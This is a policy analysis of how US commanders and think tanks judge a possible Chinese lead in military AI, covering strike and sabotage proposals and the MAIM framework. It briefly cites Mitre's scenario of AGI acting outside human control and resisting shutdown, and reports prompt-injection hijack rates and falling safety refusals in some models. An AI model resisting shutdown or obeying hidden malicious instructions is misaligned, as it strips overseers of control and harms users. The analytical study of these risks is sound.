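General Charles Q. Brown became the Air Force's chief of staff in August 2020 and published a short paper that month called *Accelerate Change or Lose*. He warned that the Air Force might lose a war against China or Russia if it did not move faster. He mainly criticized the service's own bureaucracy, and AI was a small part of his argument.

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2019 to 2023, considered AI much more important. He thought the nature of war was permanent, but that AI, robotics and precision weapons were changing its character (how armies fight and with what weapons) more deeply than anything before them. In 2021 he said the country that mastered such technologies could have a decisive advantage at the start of the next war, but that it would also have to adapt its doctrine and train its leaders. In 2023 he expected advanced countries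 to need 10 to 15 years to make large parts of their forces robotic. On that timescale, a country that fell behind would have time to catch up.

In September 2024, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then chief of naval operations, set a nearer deadline of 2027 for the Navy to be ready to fight China. Her plan also called for more robotic and autonomous systems. She took the date from Xi's reported order that his army be able to invade Taiwan by then, not from an estimate of Chinese AI.

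### Chaillan's claim that China had already won

The most quoted warning of these years came from a civilian, Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer. He resigned in September 2021 and told the Financial Times the next month that the United States would have no chance against China in 15 to 20 years, calling the outcome "already a done deal". He blamed Pentagon bureaucracy, poor cyber defenses, long debates about AI ethics and the reluctance of companies such as Google to work with the military. He was speaking for himself, although his former title made the warning sound official.

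Chaillan soon softened the claim, saying he meant that the United States would lose unless it acted at once. Even the AI commission, in its report seven months before the interview, had described a Chinese lead as a future danger. Chaillan also ignored American advantages in chips and computing power. His claim has held up poorly, since most estimates still put American models ahead. His complaints about bureaucracy have held up better, and Hegseth now makes many of them.

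### Paparo on a "tenuous" lead

Admiral Samuel Paparo heads Indo-Pacific Command and would lead American forces in a war with China. On April 21, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored a bill to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones for advanced chips, asked him whether China had an edge in military AI. Paparo replied that the United States was ahead in language models, AI agents and computing power, while China had advantages in robotics (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Indo-Pacific Command*, 2026). He called the American lead "tenuous" and put it at six to 12 months at most.

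Paparo's warning was fairly modest for a commander requesting funding. He estimated a slightly longer US lead than many researchers did, and he didn't explain how he had measured it.

Paparo came close to saying that a lead in AI would be decisive when he said that whoever mastered it would have "the offset advantage in the 21st century". But much like Mattis and Hegseth, he thought adopting the technology was more important than mastering it.

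Paparo was most forthright about chips. When Senator Jack Reed raised Trump's decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China, Paparo said he had "deep concerns with anything" that would give China a better AI-powered headquarters than his own. Banks then asked whether more advanced AI would likely make the Chinese army fight better at the expense of American troops. "Not likely, undoubtedly," Paparo answered. He never directly criticized Trump's decision, but his testimony is the clearest example of a commander publicly favoring a coercive option, which was to deny China chips.

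Paparo said much less about Chinese AI in his written statement for the hearing, *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture* (Paparo, 2026), than he did when asked about it. The section on China's nuclear weapons, missiles and pressure on Taiwan never mentions AI. Elsewhere he treats AI mainly as a way for American commanders to decide faster. He gave a public estimate of the American lead because Banks asked for one.

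Paparo wrote in his written statement that in a crisis American forces would act faster than any adversary to obtain "first mover advantage while mitigating the risk of miscalculation". He meant moving first in the crisis, not being first to invent something. This is the wish to take the initiative that Posen describes. It is not a reason to attack a laboratory in peacetime, but it could make a confrontation over Taiwan more dangerous, because each side would have less time to check whether the other was about to attack.

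### Rudd and the civilians at the Cyber Command hearing

A week later Banks put nearly the same questions to General Joshua Rudd, who had recently taken over both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. Rudd would probably have to carry out any presidential order for the military to sabotage a Chinese AI program through its computers. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), he reveals very little, agreeing that the Chinese army uses AI but asking to leave the details for a closed session. When Banks asked what would happen if the United States lost its advantage, Rudd said that his team was working furiously to prevent that, and that if it pressed hard enough "we'll be okay".

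Only civilians expressed alarm at this hearing. Senator Elissa Slotkin said that winning the AI race was equivalent to winning the nuclear race, "like whoever gets there first". The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did so in 1945.

Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, told the senators that a purely defensive posture was no longer enough. She promised "proactive, relentless disruption" that would erode adversaries' cyber capabilities and "dismantle their infrastructure". Sutton was talking about hackers such as those behind Volt Typhoon, but her words could cover more if officials began to treat advanced AI models as weapons. Slotkin said that Anthropic was testing its new Mythos model "like a weapon", by letting about 50 companies use it to look for flaws. The two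 statements could be combined to argue that a Chinese laboratory training a similar model was part of China's cyber infrastructure, although nobody at the hearing made that argument.

In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) wrote that AI "holds the potential to change the character of war", whereas Milley thought the change was already under way. Rudd also wrote that the advantage goes to the side that builds and updates AI models quickly "while also denying similar advantages to adversaries". He seems to have meant keeping hackers out, because the rest of the sentence describes those adversaries as trying to exploit American systems and data. Quoted alone, though, the phrase sounds like a case for sabotage.

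Officers still use some language that their civilian superiors have dropped. Senator Jacky Rosen pointed out on April 21 that the 2026 National Defense Strategy no longer calls China the "pacing challenge". A week later, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, used the term twice while sitting next to a political appointee.

### What the officers ask for

The armed forces would want most of what the officers requested whether or not China was close to a breakthrough. In April 2025 Paparo asked the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) for "additional sustained investment" in long-range weapons, missile defense and supplies, with an emphasis on autonomy and AI. Rudd praised the authority Congress had given Cyber Command over nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget, and wanted quicker ways to turn research into working tools.

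General Dan Caine, whom Trump made chairman of the Joint Chiefs in April 2025, has focused on industry. He told Congress in a written statement that the Pentagon must move weapons buying "to a wartime footing". DOD News' *Caine calls on industry* (2025) reports that in June 2025 he asked an audience of AI companies for help and listed threats that included China's military growth, Russia's war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear program. Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2026 that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do".

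Paparo's reason for wanting drones does not fit the theory that officers favor offense. The traditional rule is that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength. Paparo told the Senate Armed Services Committee that masses of cheap drones could raise the ratio to 20 or even 100 to one, which "favors the defender". By Van Evera's reasoning, a president who accepted this would have less reason to fear a stronger China. But Paparo was talking about troops trying to seize land, and the ratio does not apply to cyber sabotage or a missile aimed at a data center. He also told the senators that he would like 200 B-21 bombers, partly for "penetrating strike", which could reach targets deep inside China.

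Requests for new doctrine come from civilians as well as officers. In July 2026 Hung Cao, the acting secretary of the Navy, signed a plan called the Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) lists measures less warlike than the plan's title: better data, computing equipment, training, partnerships with companies, and a five-step "Bits2Effects Cycle" for learning faster than an enemy. The announcement names no rival country. Its riskiest item is probably a promise to "push risk determinations to the lowest level", which would let more junior staff decide when an AI system is safe enough to use. Like Hegseth's memorandum, the announcement uses warlike language mainly to speed up the Navy's own offices.

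### Whether any officer has proposed force

At the April 2026 hearings, neither Paparo nor Rudd called for sabotaging or bombing a Chinese AI program, and press reports of Caine's speeches on AI mention no such proposal. Of all officers, these three are probably the ones whose advice on this question would matter most. Many other generals and admirals speak at conferences every year, so one of them may have suggested it without attracting much attention. No senator at either hearing asked whether the United States could or should stop a Chinese program, which makes the commanders' silence less informative.

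The closest thing to such a proposal came in April 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton asked Paparo what he most needed to deter a war over Taiwan. Paparo named cyber and space weapons that could deceive Chinese forces and destroy their "ability to see and sense". Such weapons would attack Chinese computers, perhaps including some that run AI, but their purpose would be to stop an invasion.

Senior officers openly support offensive operations in general. Rudd told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Cyber Command had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before, and that it had to be able to offer "offensive options". Paparo strongly supported the war with Iran that began at the end of February 2026, saying that success there would help deter China. He also expected China's nuclear arsenal to nearly double within five years, which is a good reason to treat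 a strike on China differently.

### Milley's calls to General Li

Milley tried to prevent a war with China that neither government wanted. He called General Li Zuocheng, the chief of China's Joint Staff Department, on October 30, 2020, and again on January 8, 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Before the first call, American intelligence had suggested that Chinese leaders feared a surprise American attack. Milley told Li that none was coming. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's *Peril* (2021), he also promised to call Li beforehand if the United States decided to attack.

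Trump and his supporters accused Milley of treason. Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that he was certain Trump had not intended to attack China, that he had been conveying this to the Chinese, and that civilian officials had known about the calls. Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary at the time of the second call, said he had not authorized it.

A similar call could help if Beijing came to believe that Washington was about to attack China's AI laboratories. But Milley was denying a plan that he believed did not exist, so his calls do not show what a chairman would say to China, or to the president, if the president were considering an attack. Li also had reason to discount Milley's promise, because a president can overrule a general. After the accusations against Milley, a later chairman might hesitate to make such a call.

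### Why public testimony is a poor guide to private advice

Congress uses posture hearings to help decide what to spend on the armed forces, so officers have good reason to sound dissatisfied. When Senator Joni Ernst asked Paparo whether the United States was exporting energy to its allies fast enough, he replied, "I never, ever affirm satisfaction with where we are in terms of national strength." In the same two hours, he supported building 16 new ballistic missile submarines instead of 12, a natural gas project in Alaska, and research on Bitcoin.

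Caine has described American strength in different ways. Before the Senate confirmed him, he wrote that the country lacked the "throughput, responsiveness, or agility" to deter its adversaries, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. As chairman, he wrote that the American advantage "continues to grow" as the military adopts AI. In a video for a Google event on government technology, covered by MeriTalk, he warned that adversaries were "building faster, integrating more aggressively". All three statements support spending more, and all may be true, since a country can have better technology but slower factories.

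Senators often express alarm about Chinese AI themselves. In May, one opened a subcommittee hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) by describing China as "rapidly closing the gap in artificial intelligence," then asked how the Pentagon could field new technology faster. An officer who disputes such a claim risks weakening the case for the defense budget.

Officers also have reason to avoid contradicting the president. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed Brown, who had succeeded Milley as chairman, and Franchetti. In April it dismissed General Timothy Haugh, then the head of Cyber Command. None of the dismissals had a known connection to Chinese AI, but these officers' successors will have noticed them. Caine began his first posture statement as chairman, *Statement of General John Daniel Caine, USAF* (2025), by thanking Hegseth and Trump for their trust.

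The most important statements may be secret. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) questioned Hegseth and Caine in a classified session on April 30 before their public hearing, and senators also met Rudd in private before his public hearing. At Rudd's hearing, Slotkin spoke of a "classified AI race" that they could not discuss in the open. What officers tell the president is even more closely guarded. Milley's calls became widely known only after Woodward and Costa wrote about them, eight months after the second call.

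## How think tanks assess what a Chinese AI lead would do

Pentagon strategies and officers' testimony contain little about whether a Chinese lead in AI would be decisive. Think tanks have studied the question more directly, and they disagree. In the debate over preventive attack, a lead counts as decisive only if China could use it to take something vital from the United States before Americans could copy the new capability or find a defense.

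### Mitre and Predd's five problems

The best-known case for alarm comes from RAND, where Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a short paper on AGI in February 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the argument to a Senate subcommittee the next month. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He then listed five problems that AGI could cause:

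- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly make possible a weapon that gives its owner a large first-mover advantage.
- Systemic shifts: AGI might change the balance of global power as armed forces adopt it on a large scale.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: AGI might act outside human control and resist attempts to turn it off.
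- Instability: the race for AGI might lead to conflict, partly because governments would act on what they believed about the technology.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", a play on the Cold War term for a nuclear attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. An AGI would find and exploit the flaws in an enemy's networks so well that the enemy could not hit back through cyberspace. Even if the strike worked perfectly, it would be decisive only if it also disabled the victim's submarines, bombers and missiles, or if the victim chose not to use them, and Mitre does not argue that either would happen.

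Mitre describes what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Planners need that kind of work, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes a similar approach, setting aside whether AGI will arrive and examining how it would affect competition with China. But a list of possibilities can't show that a Chinese lead would probably be decisive. Of the possibilities Mitre lists, only wonder weapons and systemic shifts depend much on which country is ahead, since an American AGI could also escape control or help an amateur build a weapon. In discussing systemic shifts, Mitre writes that military history suggests adopting a technology matters more than inventing it, which counts against the wonder weapon scenario.

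Mitre warned in a later talk that progress on one of these problems could make another worse, according to NSI's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, rushing to build a wonder weapon before China does would add to the instability.

### The model tests in *Red Lines*

Remler (2026), in the CNAS report *Red Lines*, looks at what Chinese AI can already do and sorts the dangers into three domains. The kinetic domain covers military operations, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The cognitive domain covers censorship, surveillance, propaganda and espionage. The economic-technological domain covers industrial strength and other countries' dependence on Chinese technology.

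In each domain, Chinese AI can harm the United States in two ways. The Chinese Communist Party can use AI itself, as when its army plans an operation with a commercial model. Chinese models can also spread abroad, where an Iranian hacker might download one or a foreign government might come to rely on one.

Remler draws on public tests, company documents, reports of past attacks and interviews. These are some of the results he cites, in percent:

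| What the test measured | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated software problems solved | About 50 for the leading models | More than 55 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Software tasks completed through a command line | Kimi K2.5: 50.8; GLM-5: 56.2 | GPT-5.2: 54; Claude Opus 4.6: 65 |
| Attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions that succeeded | DeepSeek-R1: almost 77 | o1-preview: 27 |
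| Party talking points in answers about Chinese politics and history | DeepSeek-R1-0528, in Chinese: 25.7 | OpenAI and Anthropic models: 1.4 to 3.6 |

Remler thinks the software scores are good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning, but not for wider military use. Large models need too much energy to run on most weapons, respond too slowly over a network, and work poorly under jamming. He calls these engineering and bureaucratic problems, which smaller models might partly solve.

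Remler's cyber evidence comes mostly from CyBench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises. Several Chinese models could handle common tasks but needed human help with multi-step attacks, while GPT-5 could do some of a mid-level operator's work alone. Remler expected Chinese models to reach that level during 2026. Cyber tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the next month, partly supported his prediction.

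Remler plots the CyBench scores in two ways. One chart shows the American lead widening, and the other shows Chinese models approaching more dangerous levels of skill. Chinese models can improve while falling further behind, so the scores will reassure an official who wants to know who is ahead, but not a power company that has to keep hackers out. Small differences in the scores mean little because the tests used different supporting software, which can raise or lower a model's result.

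The biological evidence is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on written questions about laboratory work with viruses, while trained virologists averaged 22.6 percent. Safeguards on Chinese models have been erratic. Between versions, Tencent's models went from refusing 98 percent of harmful biology questions to refusing 6 percent, and ByteDance's went from 96 percent to 7 percent. Refusal rates recovered only after public tests exposed the drop. But answering questions is much easier than growing and spreading a pathogen, and Remler accepts that nobody knows how far these abilities raise the risk of an attack.

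In *Red Lines*, Remler does not address whether a Chinese lead would be decisive, because he thinks a dangerous Chinese model is a threat whoever is ahead. The paper is a poor argument for a preventive attack, since an attack could not recall the models that China has already released. Some of the faults he documents would hurt China too. Government testers found that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, which would be a serious weakness in a Chinese command system.

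### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what the Chinese military wants from AI. It draws on more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the military published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find the requests related to AI, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese.

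The army wanted software for a wide range of tasks, including picking out submarines in sonar data, working out the orbits of satellites, making and detecting deepfakes, and predicting social unrest from news and social media. It also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But most budgets were small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the army was mostly experimenting.

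In a Foreign Affairs article that March, which QOSHE reposted as *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), the same analysts wrote that China "is not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting that small improvements will add up. They expect any technological advantage to be hard to win and short-lived. This view fits the cautious wording of the Pentagon's December 2025 report.

The study leaves out secret purchases, and the requests it covers end just before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The requests show what the army wanted, but not what it received or whether it worked. The documents are no longer online, and CSET does not cite individual requests because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check its reading of them.

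More importantly, an army would not seek to acquire AGI through a public tender with a three-month deadline. A Chinese breakthrough would probably come from a company such as DeepSeek, whose founder describes it as a lab devoted to AGI. The requests are therefore good evidence of how the army adopts AI, but weak evidence of whether a Chinese company might suddenly leap ahead.

CSET's analysts are also concerned about steady progress, because they think quick experiments will help China keep the military gap narrow. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick use the same documents to argue for keeping American chips from China.

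Think tanks also describe obstacles that a better model would not remove. Chinese forces have little combat experience and lack much of the data needed to train military AI, such as the electronic signatures of foreign radars. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, doubts that the army has enough skilled staff and suspects that its centralized command will make AI advice harder to use. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* collected similar complaints by Chinese experts from 59 Chinese journal articles published between 2020 and 2022.

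### Why adoption may matter more than invention

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, whom Mitre cites in his testimony, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. Admirals who regarded aircraft carriers as scouts for battleships, for example, gained little from having them first. Britain built the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies did more to make carriers the center of a fleet.

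Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take decades to raise productivity because thousands of firms have to reorganize around them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically by adopting machine tools widely and training large numbers of ordinary engineers. By Ding's reasoning, a Chinese laboratory could build the world's best model without making China much stronger, at least for some years.

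Chinese policy seems to reflect some of this. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, limited resources and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might affect four contests in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. It advises American forces to use AI for mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", which lets junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. Most of these uses require new equipment and retraining, which neither the United States nor China could finish in a few months.

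In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (CSET, September 2026), Andrew Lohn argues that even a real AI lead may achieve little. A country with better AI still has to turn it into an advantage over a rival, and then turn that advantage into victory while the rival tries to stop it. Lohn compares cases from chess, athletics, finance and cybersecurity, in which better AI can be decisive, merely helpful, useless or harmful. He expects some decisive advantages, but not many, because rivals find countermeasures and other bottlenecks remain. The lead may also be too small or too brief to matter.

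History may be a poor guide if AGI can do much of the adopting itself. Mitre's million programmers could rewrite an army's software far faster than its staff could, but they could not build ships or persuade a general to trust them. Horowitz's theory allows for exceptions. Nuclear weapons were very expensive, but armed forces did not have to change much to use them. A fleet of AI-controlled drones resembles the aircraft carrier because it needs factories, trained crews and new tactics. A cyberweapon is more like a nuclear weapon, since a small unit could use it soon after a model produced it. The adoption argument is therefore weakest for the cyber strike in Mitre's example.

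### Whether AGI could undo nuclear deterrence

The most thorough reply to the wonder weapon argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND and Perry World House on how the race might end. Mitre and Horowitz helped to edit it. One contributor was James Fearon, the political scientist who explained why states that can't trust each other's promises may fight early. He considers wonder weapons and systemic shifts too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks.

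Fearon starts from the fact that a nuclear-armed country can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AGI made China or the United States much richer, wealth alone would not let either one conquer the other.

To escape this danger, a country with AGI would need to disarm its rival in a single strike or block nearly every nuclear weapon fired in return. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment. Fearon points out that thousands of steps would have to go right and that nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a strike had only 100 independent steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, all would succeed just 37 percent of the time.

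The defender could make the task harder still by using decoys, disconnecting its command computers from outside networks, or hiding its forces in randomly chosen places that no amount of intelligence could predict. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a rival could smuggle a bomb in by sea or use a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon, which Moscow developed partly because it feared American missile defenses.

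The essay relies on reasoning because no AGI exists to test. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He also accepts that AGI might make a first strike somewhat more promising, which could set off a new arms race and make leaders more nervous in a crisis. His argument is strongest when both countries have time to adapt.

Nuclear weapons also protect a country's own survival better than its distant interests. Fearon thinks AGI could help China find and disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, though he guesses better targeting would help defenders more overall. A lead in AI might therefore let China win a battle in the western Pacific while nuclear weapons still protected the United States itself.

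If Fearon is right, a Chinese success is less likely to be decisive (a lower d in the simple test for a preventive attack). An attack on China would also be more harmful (a higher C), because American AI could not reliably disarm China either.

Fearon worries more about AGI that helps small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or spread propaganda that destroys public trust. Remler largely agrees, but he blames the Chinese political system for much of the danger, while Fearon thinks the United States and China might share an interest in reducing it.

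### Whether uncertainty is the greater danger

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when neither country knows what the other has. Like Work, she thinks AI is harder to observe than missiles, and a government that can't tell how close its rival is may assume the worst and act too soon. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other's capabilities and intentions contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

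She concludes that a faster race could be safer if both governments could follow its progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. But this depends on the openness she assumes, and she acknowledges that a country hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regards speed itself as the danger. He draws his evidence mostly from companies, which have shortened testing of new models from months to weeks or days and whose policies let them relax safeguards if competitors do. He also comes closest to endorsing coercion. In extreme cases, he would have a coalition threaten "security actions" against a state that broke agreed safety standards and created an imminent danger. The same rules would apply to the United States, so this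 differs from attacking China for being ahead.

Karl Mueller of RAND warns that even if a disarming strike is impossible, a president might still attack out of fear of one. An intelligence report that separates what China has from what it might have would help that president, even if it could not show how close China was.

### Where the disagreement is about facts and where it is about risk

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Their definitions differ, but they can't both be right about how fast AI will advance.

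Remler and CSET's analysts differ in emphasis on how easily the Chinese army can use commercial AI. Remler stresses that no Chinese company can refuse the party's demands, while CSET's analysts stress missing data, inexperienced officers and untested prototypes. Evidence of which models Chinese units use, and how well they work in exercises, would help settle this. The best evidence on whether an AI could disable a well-defended military network would come from secret tests in which it attacked American systems.

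Mitre and Fearon may disagree less about facts than they seem to. Mitre says a wonder weapon is possible, and Fearon says it is too unlikely to justify extreme measures. Both could accept a 5 percent chance that a Chinese success would be decisive and that China would use it. If p is 0.9, the loss is 100, and an attack would remove 60 percent of the danger, the attack's expected benefit would be 2.7, far less than the cost of 30 in the earlier examples. A defensive measure that removed as much of the danger at a cost of 2 would be worthwhile.

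How much to spend on such preparations depends partly on how much risk a government will accept, which can't be determined by testing AI models. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* starts from the premise that nobody can be certain how AI will develop, and urges officials to debate competing strategies. Pessimism is a reasonable basis for building defenses, but a planner who assumes the worst about Chinese AI should also assume the worst about an attack on it, which might miss the important computers and still provoke Chinese retaliation.

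## What think tanks propose to do about it

Proposals for dealing with a Chinese breakthrough range from military strikes to arms control. In a December commentary, CNAS (2025) described an American debate ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military preemption, and called for humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. Few analysts publicly argue for bombing Chinese data centers, but some want the US government to study the option, and others want it to threaten sabotage.

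### Stokes on strikes, theft and talks

The most controversial proposal of 2026 came from Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific program. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, which appeared on August 27, he divides the approach to AGI into four phases:

- both countries are pursuing AGI;
- one country is on the cusp of it;
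- one country has it and the other does not;
- both countries have it.

A strike to stop China from getting AGI first would make most sense when China was about to succeed, because there might be little worth destroying before then and a later strike would be too late. But Stokes warns that these stages may be hard to tell apart if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. Washington might then attack a program that was still years from success, or learn only afterward that China had succeeded.

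Stokes does discuss force. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, he writes that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Either country could be the laggard, so the same reasoning applies to a Chinese attack on American laboratories. Stokes also wants the government to consider military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has one. He cites China's progress in robotics as evidence that it could surprise the United States. This evidence is weak, because a country can build excellent robots without being close to AGI.

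Stokes writes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. But a laboratory with backups elsewhere might lose only a few months. Stokes acknowledges that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the United States and China. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, quotes him as calling it the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

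Stokes makes nine recommendations, none of them for an attack. The closest is to hold a scenario exercise on "when and how" the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event a week after publication, he added that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. This seems worth doing, because officials may find that they could never get the necessary evidence, and it would be better to learn that before a crisis. But an exercise on "when and how" to intervene skips the question of whether to intervene at all, so the players will probably end up choosing some kind of intervention.

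Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft could replace a strike, because a Chinese lead would hardly be decisive if American spies could erase it within months. He thinks China's record of stealing American technology justifies doing so, but concedes that US intelligence agencies have not done this kind of work for decades. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. Washington could argue that the agreement doesn't cover AGI because it is a matter of defense, though Beijing could say the same about much of what it has taken. If a Chinese security team found the spies, it might also assume they had come to destroy the model.

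The rest of the report is much calmer. Stokes argues that neither country would gain dominance automatically by building AGI. It would also have to get the system to do valuable things more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. He also doubts that China is racing for AGI the way Silicon Valley is. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it "is not the North Star" for Chinese AI developers and may never be. He wants diplomatic channels with China on AI and a technical system for tracking how close anyone is to AGI. In a separate article, which CNAS summarized in September, he and Remler urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi and agree on ways to prevent accidents.

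Stokes wants officials to study a strike, but his own analysis gives little support for one. He doubts that a Chinese lead would be decisive, expects a strike to be very dangerous, and favors several milder measures.

### The reaction to Stokes

News coverage gave many readers a different impression. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran the headline "US urged to consider military strikes", which was fair but incomplete. Other outlets made the claim stronger. An AI-generated entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, was titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). A week later, the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented bombing as Stokes's advice. Wilkins told readers that Stokes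 assumes AGI is inevitable, but Stokes leaves that question open.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, objected to the idea itself. He told the South China Morning Post that strikes would "risk starting a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He said it would be "the height of recklessness" to attack data centers because of how China might or might not use them later.

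Stokes and Hartung agree about the danger of war but differ on whether to plan for strikes anyway. Stokes compares the task to the one officials faced early in the nuclear age, when they had to learn how the weapons worked before they could make sensible policy. Hartung's point about future use is harder to answer, because it applies to any preventive attack. A data center that trains an AGI looks much like one that trains a chatbot, and the same one may train both. An exercise could at least make officials specify what evidence would distinguish the two uses.

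Planning strikes in public also has a drawback. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (华侨网, 2026), a report on a Chinese-language news site, acknowledged that a think-tank paper is not government policy but argued that discussing strikes so openly makes the atmosphere more hostile. It cited Hartung as proof that Americans also found the idea reckless. Chinese officials who know the proposal only from such articles will not have read about Stokes's doubts or his support for talks.

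### MAIM and the threat of sabotage

Stokes wants officials to study sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is more coercive in that it would make the threat of sabotage a permanent part of relations between the great powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt chaired the AI commission, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts.

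Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when a country races to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and that doing so would be relatively easy. If the country loses control of the system, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals may be at its mercy. The methods range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. A government that expects such sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe that the leading AI powers are already in it.

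Rivals' fear would depend on what superintelligence could do, and Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country coerce its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but would leave their nuclear weapons usable. A "strategic monopoly" would make those weapons useless too, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by stopping every missile. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country facing such a monopoly to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors. Only the monopoly would clearly threaten a nuclear power's survival, and Fearon's essay for RAND gives good reasons to think it would be very hard to achieve.

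MAIM applies to the United States as much as to China. American laboratories were ahead when the paper appeared, so American projects were the more likely targets. An official who cited MAIM to justify sabotaging a Chinese laboratory would have to accept that Beijing could use the same argument first.

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and the United States to make more of its own advanced chips in case China attacks Taiwan.

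### Where the likeness to nuclear deterrence fails

Hendrycks and colleagues named MAIM after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. MAIM differs from MAD in several ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
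| When a country carries out the threat | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
| How clear the trigger is | Usually very clear | Ambiguous |
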